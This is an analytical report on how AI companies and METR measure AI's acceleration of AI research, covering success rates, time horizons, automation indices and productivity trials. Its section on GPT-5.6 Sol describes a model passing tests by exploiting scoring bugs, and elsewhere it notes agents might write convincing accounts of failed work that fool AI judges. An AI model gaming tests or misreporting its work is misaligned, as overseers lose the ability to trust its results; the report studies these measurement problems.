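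AI may have caused only part of this increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Output initially jumped by about 12 per cent, and most of the gain came gradually as developers used the tools more. The size of the effect is uncertain, as two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

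A public target gives people a reason to inflate the number, for instance by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. They could not measure the value of the extra code.

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped largely by automating review. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, as before.

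Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Neither measure is a sensitive test of quality, because lenient reviewers can keep the merge rate high and nobody reverses a fault they haven't noticed. The company also had unusually good conditions for using AI, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. In projects from before 2022, the estimated increase in output from adopting AI was only about 12 per cent and was not statistically significant. Frontier AI companies may have similar budgets, but they also have older code that is difficult to change.

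Open-source projects also merge a lot of AI-assisted code with little discussion. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found a smaller gap between those with and without a trace of AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of those without one, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with one. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI code.

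However, human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI, so a merged line may have received less human scrutiny in 2026 than in 2024. If the same is true at Anthropic, part of the eightfold rise reflects code becoming easier to merge.

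## How often agents succeed at research tasks

A merged change shows that a reviewer accepted an agent's work, but a count of merged changes leaves out the requests that agents failed to fulfil. To count failures too, OpenAI and Anthropic have AI models read records of their staff's sessions with coding agents and judge how each session ended.

### From a session to a success rate

A session record contains a person's request, the agent's steps and anything the person wrote along the way. In OpenAI's version of the method, a model reads the record and estimates how long a skilled human would have needed for the task, which puts the task in a bucket such as two to four hours. The model then looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. If a researcher asked an agent to repair a crashed training run, the evidence might be that the run restarted, or that she told the agent to try again.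 OpenAI drops tasks whose outcome remains uncertain. The success rate for a bucket is the share of its remaining tasks that succeeded.

Dropping the uncertain cases can change the success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 end without a clear outcome. Without the unclear sessions, the success rate is 67 per cent (40 of 60), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if they all failed, to 80 per cent, if they all succeeded. The unclear cases probably also differ from the clear ones. A team can quickly see whether a crashed run has restarted, but may need weeks to find out whether an analysis was right. Published rates therefore overrepresent work that is easy to check.

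### The rates at OpenAI

In its September post, OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 across several groups of tasks. It counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and its chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If 60 out of 100 tasks of that length succeeded, for instance, agents completed fewer than 30 without help.

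In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI updated its method between the two reports, so one can't simply join the two series.

The value of a 46 per cent success rate depends on how much time a failure wastes. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and that instructing an agent and checking its result takes her twenty minutes. If a failed attempt leaves her with the whole task still to do, she needs twenty minutes plus, on average, 54 per cent of three hours, or just under two hours in total. At March's rate of 23 per cent, she would have needed about 2 hours 40 minutes. Doubling the success rate raises her speed-up on these tasks from about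 1.1 to 1.5. This assumes that she recognises every failure. If she misses one and builds on it, she could lose far more than three hours.

Success also varies with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with two more figures from its report, for technical questions and environments, which appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

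| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 54 percentage points, more than twice the rise in either time bucket between March and October. An agent may therefore be reliable at monitoring training runs but still be a poor choice for starting them.

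### The rates at Anthropic

Anthropic sorts sessions by how open-ended the task is, from trivial through routine and substantial to open-ended, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, from about 26 per cent to 76 per cent in May 2026.

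In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

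Anthropic's 76 per cent and OpenAI's 46 per cent are weak evidence about whose agents are better. How open-ended a problem is doesn't determine how long it takes a person, since an open-ended problem can take twenty minutes and a well-specified one a week. The companies also seem to treat doubtful outcomes differently. If Anthropic includes every session and counts only clear successes, the success rate for the 100 sessions in the earlier example would be 40 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under OpenAI's rule.

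### AI models as judges

Anthropic's judge belongs to the same family of models as the agents it assesses. If a Claude agent makes a mistake about how a training program works, a Claude judge may well make the same one. The judge may also rely too heavily on an agent's final report that everything now runs.

However, a judge whose leniency stays constant cannot produce a rise on its own. In the most extreme case, agents failed at every open-ended task in late 2025 and the judge wrongly passed 26 per cent of them. If it still passed 26 per cent of failures in May, a measured success rate of 76 per cent would mean that agents really succeeded at about 68 per cent of the tasks. Leniency is a greater problem if it grows, which could happen if Anthropic replaced the judge with a newer model, or if newer agents wrote more convincing accounts of failed work. A change in the mix of tasks could also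 produce a rise.

Anthropic checked for bias in a different experiment, in which a Claude judge compared researchers' next steps with steps that models proposed. In 127 cases where the researcher's step was strong, the judge preferred the model's only about 20 per cent of the time. So the judge does not automatically favour AI, but choosing the better of two suggestions is a different task from noticing that finished work is wrong. Anthropic could check the success rates more directly by having people grade a random sample of the same sessions and publishing how often they agreed with the judge, but it reports no such comparison.

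### Interventions and the choice of tasks

Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, including on the most complex tasks. This is good evidence that Claude's work has improved if staff still check it as carefully as before. But people may check less as they come to trust agents, which would make interventions rarer even if the work had not improved. A session can also look successful when the researcher doesn't find the fault until a week later, or gives up without saying so and finishes the job by hand.

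Interventions also vary in length, but OpenAI's figure does not distinguish between a task on which the researcher answered one question and a task she took over for an hour.

Both companies measure only the tasks that people chose to give to agents. Suppose a researcher has twenty tasks and delegates the ten that she thinks an agent can do. If eight succeed, the success rate is 80 per cent. But if the agent would have failed at the other ten, it can do only 40 per cent of her work. This selection makes agents look more capable than they are, but it can also make their improvement look too slow, because people delegate harder tasks as agents get better. According to iXBT, OpenAI acknowledges that its figures depend partly on which tasks its staff delegate.

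### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Earlier descriptions of the goal were looser or more ambitious. Chief executive Sam Altman spoke in October 2025 of "an intern-level AI research assistant", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described it in March 2026 as an "autonomous" intern. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set, defined and measured the goal and announced the result.

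The published evidence fits most of the definition. Agents carry out well-defined tasks at OpenAI, and people often intervene on longer ones, which is compatible with human direction. The evidence is much thinner for tasks of a few days. The longest tasks for which OpenAI states a result take four to eight hours. In October, a month after the announcement, agents completed 35 per cent of these on their own, 11 percentage points less than for tasks half as long. If the rate fell by another 11 points with each doubling, agents would complete about 13 per cent of tasks lasting 16 to 32 hours, or two to four working days.

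This is a crude extrapolation, and the rate with human help would be higher. Even a 13 per cent success rate might satisfy the definition, which requires only that the system *can* carry out such tasks. Without a minimum success rate or a limit on human help, outsiders can't tell how reliable the intern is on a three-day assignment.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because testers choose the tasks in advance and give every model the same ones. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure based on such tests. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers first record how long human experts take to complete each task. They then estimate how a model's probability of success changes with that time, and find the human completion time at which the probability equals a chosen threshold, usually 50 per cent.

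For the second step, METR fits a curve that one can write as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, H is the model's 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which its probability of success is one half), and k measures how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80 per cent horizon is H × (1/4)^(1/k).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as about 12 hours at 50 per cent and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. These two values imply that k is roughly 0.6, which gives the following curve:

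| Human time for the task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The two horizons are far apart because the curve is shallow. If k were 2, the 80 per cent horizon would be six hours. The curve is shallow because human time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites an observation by Natalia Coelho that models do poorly on some tasks that take people less than ten minutes but very well on others that take hours or days. A model with a 12-hour horizon can therefore fail at some shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones.

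The 80 per cent horizon is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without reviewing it, but it can be more sensitive to the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and 49 minutes on the later, larger set, according to Metavert. Its 50 per cent horizon was just under five hours on both sets.

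### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build much longer ones. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could barely put an upper limit on its ability. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

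METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, but of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, it measured the human time for only five and estimated the rest. The new tasks and testing software also shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable on this set, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

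The tasks are also much tidier than most research. METR scored their "messiness" from 0 to 16, based on complications such as unclear goals. According to Second Thoughts, the mean for two of the main groups of tasks was 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly consistent results across the range it tested, but much of what AI researchers do is messier than any task in that range.

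### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different time horizons, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Cheating means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
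| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same model on the same tasks. If horizons double every four months, this difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the results robust.

Each rule measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a researcher who needs the work done and can't use a result that earned its score by cheating. But this may understate what the model can do, since it might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids assuming that it couldn't, but also removes evidence, perhaps about the tasks that the model found too hard. Counting cheating as success credits the model with completing the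 task when it only exploited a fault in the test.

The choice matters so much because the curve is shallow and there are few long tasks. With the slope implied for Opus 4.6, the horizon doubles when the odds of success rise by about half, so rescoring a few attempts can change it substantially. Company judges face the same problem when an agent meets a target by exploiting a gap in the researcher's instructions.

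### Longer tests and messier work

In November, METR published new evaluations of public models on long tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This evidence supports the claim about multi-day tasks better than OpenAI's own figures do, although METR's tasks are more controlled than the work an intern would get.

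Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is an ordinary part of AI research, so a week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers doesn't mean that a model can do a typical week of a researcher's job.

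Naam finds that agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work than in METR-style estimates. At 80 per cent success, he puts the horizon at around 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. At 50 per cent success, interpolating between OpenAI's October figures gives an unaided horizon of a little over two hours. Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, if the reported horizon of one work week uses METR's usual 50 per cent threshold.

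Part of the gap may come from differences in the expertise of the people whose times are used to measure task length. As Naam acknowledges, METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore count as one hour at OpenAI, where the staff know their own systems.

Some requests also fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as ambiguous instructions or a broken tool. These failures shorten the 80 per cent horizon proportionally much more than the 50 per cent horizon. If 15 per cent of requests failed in this way, a model with Opus 4.6's curve would have its 50 per cent horizon cut from 12 hours to about 6.6 hours, and its 80 per cent horizon from 70 minutes to seven. Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI is higher than the company's own data give because he tried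 to correct for such failures.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of work that a company can safely delegate. It is weaker evidence that the benchmarks mismeasure what models can do, because a capable person would also fail some of these requests without the context that colleagues share.

### Anthropic's code-speed test

Anthropic runs a narrower controlled test every time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as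 fast.

The test shows a large improvement in less than a year, and on this task the newer model clearly does better than a person does in a working day. It is harder to say how much better, because speed-ups multiply. Claude's 52-fold speed-up is 13 times the human's fourfold one, but measured in doublings it is 5.7 against two, or not quite three times as many. The comparison also doesn't show how far the human would get in a month.

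The figure of 52 is the speedup of one program, and it depends on how slow the program was at the start. For this reason, Anthropic warns that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". Frontier companies have spent years making their main training programs more efficient, so the same skill would speed them up far less. METR made a similar point about such tests in July, saying that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve highly optimised frontier algorithms.

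Even if the gain did carry over in full, Amdahl's law would limit its effect on research. If a 100-hour project included ten hours of waiting for small training runs, making those runs 52 times as fast would cut the project to just over 90 hours, an overall speed-up of 1.11 times. A researcher could use the faster runs to try more ideas, but she would still have to choose the ideas and decide which results to believe. In the speed test, Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success before Claude begins.

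## The share of research work that AI leads

Success rates cover only the tasks that people give to agents. Measuring how much of the whole job AI does also requires counting the work that nobody delegates. Economists who study automation do this by listing a job's tasks, rating how far machines can do each one, and combining the ratings into a figure for the job. For instance, they have used O\*NET's task lists to estimate what fraction of American workers have jobs that language models might heavily affect.

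Epoch AI published its list of AI research tasks in June 2026 to give people a common way to study AI research. It suggested tracking the fraction of tasks that AI automates and sorting records of AI use by task. By mid-September, Anthropic had published a measure of the fraction of tasks automated, and OpenAI had published a measure of AI use by task.

### Epoch AI's automation levels

Epoch rated each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much it thinks current AI systems automate the task. Anthropic writes these levels as AL0 to AL5. The table gives examples of the levels for one part of the researcher's job, monitoring a training run.

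| Level | Epoch's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | She watches the graphs and restarts crashed runs herself |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how the work is done | She asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything | A model summarises the logs and suggests causes, and she checks them and makes the repair |
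| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | She tells an agent which logs to read, then which repair to try, then when to restart |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves | She asks an agent to keep the run healthy overnight and goes over its changes in the morning |
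| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | Agents watch and repair all runs as a matter of course, and nobody checks each repair |

A person who leads a project usually has a say in its goals, but the definition of "leads" used here does not require this of an AI. An agent at AL4 starts from someone else's request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found this division of labour in its analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

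A task's level also depends on the people involved. In the same sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. With the same model, an expert might therefore hand over a whole task (AL4) that a newcomer has to direct step by step (AL3). A company could also move a task from AL3 to AL4 by supervising it less closely. A higher level is evidence that people delegate more, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a better model, more skilful users or greater trust.

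The boundary between AL4 and AL5 is hard to draw when supervision becomes a formality. If a researcher approves every overnight repair without reading it, her approval puts the work at AL4, but in practice the agent works alone. A rater using written records might see only that she approved it.

Epoch calls its own ratings quite subjective and suggests that others could improve on them, for instance with internal benchmarks. Some tasks on the list may also become unnecessary. If AI systems have other ways to communicate, they may not need to write memos summarising their findings, and memo-writing would then stay on the list at a low level even though no one needed it. Automation can also create tasks that an old list would not include, such as checking what hundreds of agents did overnight.

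### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

An AI company can base its ratings on records of its own work, which Epoch had no access to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Mint reported that Anthropic examined internal work records for the index, including Slack messages and other documentation. The company then rated research and development tasks on Epoch's scale.

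| Automation level | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5 | None in any area measured |
| AL4 | 26% |
| AL3 | More than 64% |
| AL2 or below | Less than 10% |

The last two rows follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, a share that includes the 26 per cent. In February, less than 1 per cent had been at AL4.

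Unlike the session logs behind the success rates, work records such as Slack discussions can cover work that no agent touched, so the index can include tasks that people keep for themselves. But people don't write everything down. If two managers decide over lunch to drop a project, there may be only one line about it in the records, while an agent's failed repair may leave a long thread. The records may also be vague about who did what. For example, "We fixed the data loader" could describe work at any level from AL0 to AL4.

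Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standardised methods. Unlike a judgement of whether an agent succeeded, the rating requires the model to decide how closely people directed the work. If an agent reports that it "handled" a problem, the rater might overlook instructions that a colleague gave the agent in person.

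No work is at AL5, but that depends partly on how strictly one defines the level. Epoch's definition allows a little human involvement and applies to a single task, such as monitoring a run. Mint describes AL5 as the ability to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. An agent that restarts crashed jobs every night could meet Epoch's definition but not Mint's, because a person chose the problem.

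The share of work that Claude leads is not a measure of speed-up, though some press coverage drew conclusions about speed from the index. Ghaffary wrote that Claude "drives" more than a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and called the report the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. If the 26 per cent referred to the hours that research took before AI, and Claude had cut those hours to zero while everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. The true speed-up could be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with the work at AL3.

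The index also reflects how Anthropic chooses to work, so it could change even if Claude's abilities do not. Anthropic expects, for example, that its numbers would shift if AI developers coordinated to slow down. The company plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside it and monitor these metrics, but outsiders may still see only part of what the evaluators see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

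### How weights change the result

To turn ratings for separate tasks into one percentage, one has to decide how much each task counts:

share that AI leads = total weight of tasks at AL4 or above / total weight of all tasks

For example, suppose a research team has only three tasks. AI leads coding (AL4), collaborates on running experiments (AL3) and is of marginal use in deciding what to do (AL1). The table uses invented numbers to show four ways to weight these tasks.

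| Weights | Coding | Running experiments | Deciding what to do | Share that AI leads | Share at AL3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Agent tokens | 80% | 18% | 2% | 80% | 98% |
| Current human hours | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Human hours before AI | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

AI leads between 20 and 80 per cent of the same team's work, depending on how the work is weighted. The figures are all valid, but they measure different things. Weighting by tokens shows what agents spend their effort on, weighting by current working hours shows what people spend their time on, and weighting by the hours tasks took before AI shows how much of the old job people have handed over.

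The two sets of human hours differ because of automation. Say a project used to take 100 hours: 50 for coding, 30 for running experiments and 20 for decisions. AI cuts the coding to 10 hours of instructing and checking agents, and the experiments to 20 hours. The project now takes 50 hours, and coding's share of them has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent. If better agents cut the coding to five hours, its share would fall to 11 per cent. If coding is the only work AI leads, an index weighted by current human hours would also fall from 20 to 11 per cent, because AI had become more useful.

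Token weights have the opposite problem. If agents doubled their output of code and nothing else changed, coding's share of all tokens would rise from 80 to 89 per cent, and so would the share of work that AI leads. This would happen even if the extra code were worthless and people delegated every task as before.

Counting all tasks equally avoids both effects but makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the job. Splitting coding into writing experiments, debugging, testing and maintaining infrastructure gives the team six tasks instead of three. AI then leads four of the six, or 67 per cent. Epoch tried to split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also divided work that involves "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, more finely than other work, because people disagree about how well AI will do it. Counting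 Epoch's tasks equally therefore gives this work more weight than it would have in a coarser list.

None of the four sets of weights measures how important a task is. In its Economic Index report, which covers the wider economy, Anthropic weights the tasks in each occupation by their importance to the job and by Claude's success rate at them. Including success rates changed its estimates of jobs' exposure to AI. To do the same for AI research, someone would have to judge how much each task contributes to progress, and researchers would probably disagree.

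Mint, Raj and Business Today report the 26 per cent without explaining how Anthropic weighted the work. From their accounts alone, the figure could mean a quarter of the tasks, of what people and agents discuss at work, or of some other total. Readers therefore can't safely compare it with another company's figure, even if both companies use Epoch's scale.

The choice of weights matters less for the direction of change. If no task had changed level since February, AL4's share could have risen from 1 to 26 per cent only if the work already there had grown about 35-fold relative to all other work. Agent tokens might conceivably shift that much in half a year, but people's working hours would not. A substantial amount of work must therefore have moved up to AL4, unless Anthropic weighted by something as volatile as tokens or rated more generously in August.

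### Thresholds between levels

A small change in how people work can produce a large change in the share at AL4. Automation tends to increase gradually, as when a researcher goes from giving an agent ten instructions per task to giving it one. But at some point the task's rating changes from AL3 to AL4, and its entire weight then counts toward the AL4 share.

A small rise in automation can move the index a lot. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally weighted tasks, levels can be fractional and are spread evenly from 3.0 to just under 4.0 in February. The rater rounds down, so none counts as AL4 and the index is zero. If every task rises by 0.26 of a level by August, 26 of them reach AL4 and the index rises to 26 per cent.

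The jump could come from an even smaller change if many tasks started close to the threshold. With 26 tasks at 3.95 and the other 74 at 3.2, a rise of 0.05 in every task would be enough. Both cases give the same share in August, but the share would grow differently afterward. If every task rose by another 0.26, AI would lead 52 per cent of the tasks in the evenly spread case but no additional tasks in the bunched case, where the remaining 74 would reach only 3.51. Extending a line from 1 and 26 per cent to predict when AI will lead most of the research assumes that the tasks are spread roughly evenly.

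The threshold also makes the result sensitive to how generously the rater scores. In the evenly spread case, a rater who became a tenth of a level more generous between February and August would report 36 per cent instead of 26. This could plausibly happen if Anthropic used a newer model for the later ratings, or if people began to describe agents' contributions differently on Slack.

A threshold can also hide progress. The share at AL4 would not change if AI went from occasionally helping with a task (AL1) to doing large chunks of it (AL3). It also would not change if an agent went from needing five corrections per task to needing one, since both count as AL4. The share at AL3 or above captures some of the first kind of change, but it is already over 90 per cent and has little room to rise.

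If a quarter of the work moved from AL3 to AL4 and nothing else changed, the average level rose by 0.25. That sounds much smaller than a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, but the average can also mislead, because it counts the step from AL0 to AL1, where a researcher starts looking things up with a chatbot, as equal to the step from AL3 to AL4, where she stops directing each part of the work.

### OpenAI's classification of agent tokens

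OpenAI applied Epoch's list to a different quantity, the tokens that its researchers' coding agents use. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, agents were producing more tokens in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

High-level planning was a minimal share of these tokens, but it may still have grown fast. If it stayed at 1 per cent of tokens while the total grew twentyfold, researchers would be using agents for twenty times as much planning as before. The share also leaves out work people do without an agent. Researchers who set their priorities without consulting agents produce no planning tokens, whether this takes 5 or 50 per cent of their day.

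Token counts also don't measure the automation level. An agent that writes 1,000 lines of code under step-by-step direction may use as many tokens as one that writes them from a single request, but Anthropic's index would put the first at AL3 and the second at AL4. Tokens are easy to count, though, and OpenAI only has to judge what kind of work they were used for, not who was in charge. Its method is better for showing where the use of agents is growing, and Anthropic's for showing how people and agents divide a piece of work.

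Neither method shows on its own that agents have replaced human work, but OpenAI has separate evidence of this for technical help. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers were running more experiments, which would normally lead to more questions, so agents are a likely reason for the decline, although better tools or documentation could have contributed.

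There is no such evidence for high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so agents' small share of planning partly reflects a choice about who decides. It may also reflect agents' weak judgement. Work records and token counts can't separate these explanations, because both cover the jobs people currently give to AI. Testing whether an agent could choose research directions well would require letting it choose some and comparing the results with those from directions people chose.

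## How much more productive researchers become

Handing work to agents does not by itself make a researcher more productive. People also easily confuse how much faster she does her old tasks, how much more she produces, and how much more that output is worth. These three measures can differ widely, as an example from METR's May survey report shows.

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website for her project. Building it by hand would have taken 30 times as long, so she would not have built it without AI. She spends the other 36 hours working as she always did, without AI.

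| Question | Calculation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster do her old tasks go? | 36 hours of old work still take 36 hours | 1.0 |
| How much more does she produce, counted in hours of work by hand? | (36 + 4 × 30) / 40 | 3.9 |
| How much more is her work worth, if the website is worth five hours of her usual work? | (36 + 5) / 40 | 1.025 |

As with the 800 fixes at Anthropic, AI's contribution in the 3.9 figure includes labour that nobody would otherwise have done. The gain is the difference between the value of the website and that of four more hours of ordinary work. That difference can also be large. If a visitor to the website spots an error that would have ruined the researcher's next paper, the four hours she spent on the site may be her most valuable of the year, and a measure of speed on old tasks would not include that gain.

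Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. In one version, respondents estimated how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, the team would have to hire. METR had expected an even wider gap between speed and value.

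Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents were METR's own staff and contacts, so the medians may not hold for researchers at AI companies. The medians for speed and value differ by a factor of at least 1.5 among the same people, so the result depends on which of the two a survey asks about.

### Randomised trials

All of these answers depend on the respondent's guess about work without AI. A randomised trial replaces the guess with a measurement. In METR's version, developers describe the tasks they intend to do, and each task is then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The two groups of tasks should therefore be about equally hard, so any difference in average completion time beyond chance variation should be due to AI.

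METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, but they believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

This result is out of date as a measure of speed, because agents have improved a great deal since then. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant to any survey about productivity, because they were wrong even about whether AI had helped with tasks they had just done themselves. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

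METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider these data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. The table shows METR's (2026) estimates for both trials.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
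|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Cutting task time by 18 per cent is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Both intervals for the second trial also include a small slowdown, so the data alone don't establish that AI helped.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that required them to do half their work by hand. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to refuse.

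Suppose this developer has one such issue and five others that each take four hours with or without AI. All six would take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a speed-up of 1.8. If the developer submits only the four-hour issues, METR measures no speed-up. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. But the 1.8 may be too high for the same reason as the 3.9 in the website example, since without AI the developer might never have spent 20 hours on that issue.

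Completion times also became harder to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest tasks, work without AI looks quicker than it is. Others let an agent run on one task while they worked on something else, and found it hard to report how long the first had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, for instance with more or fewer tests.

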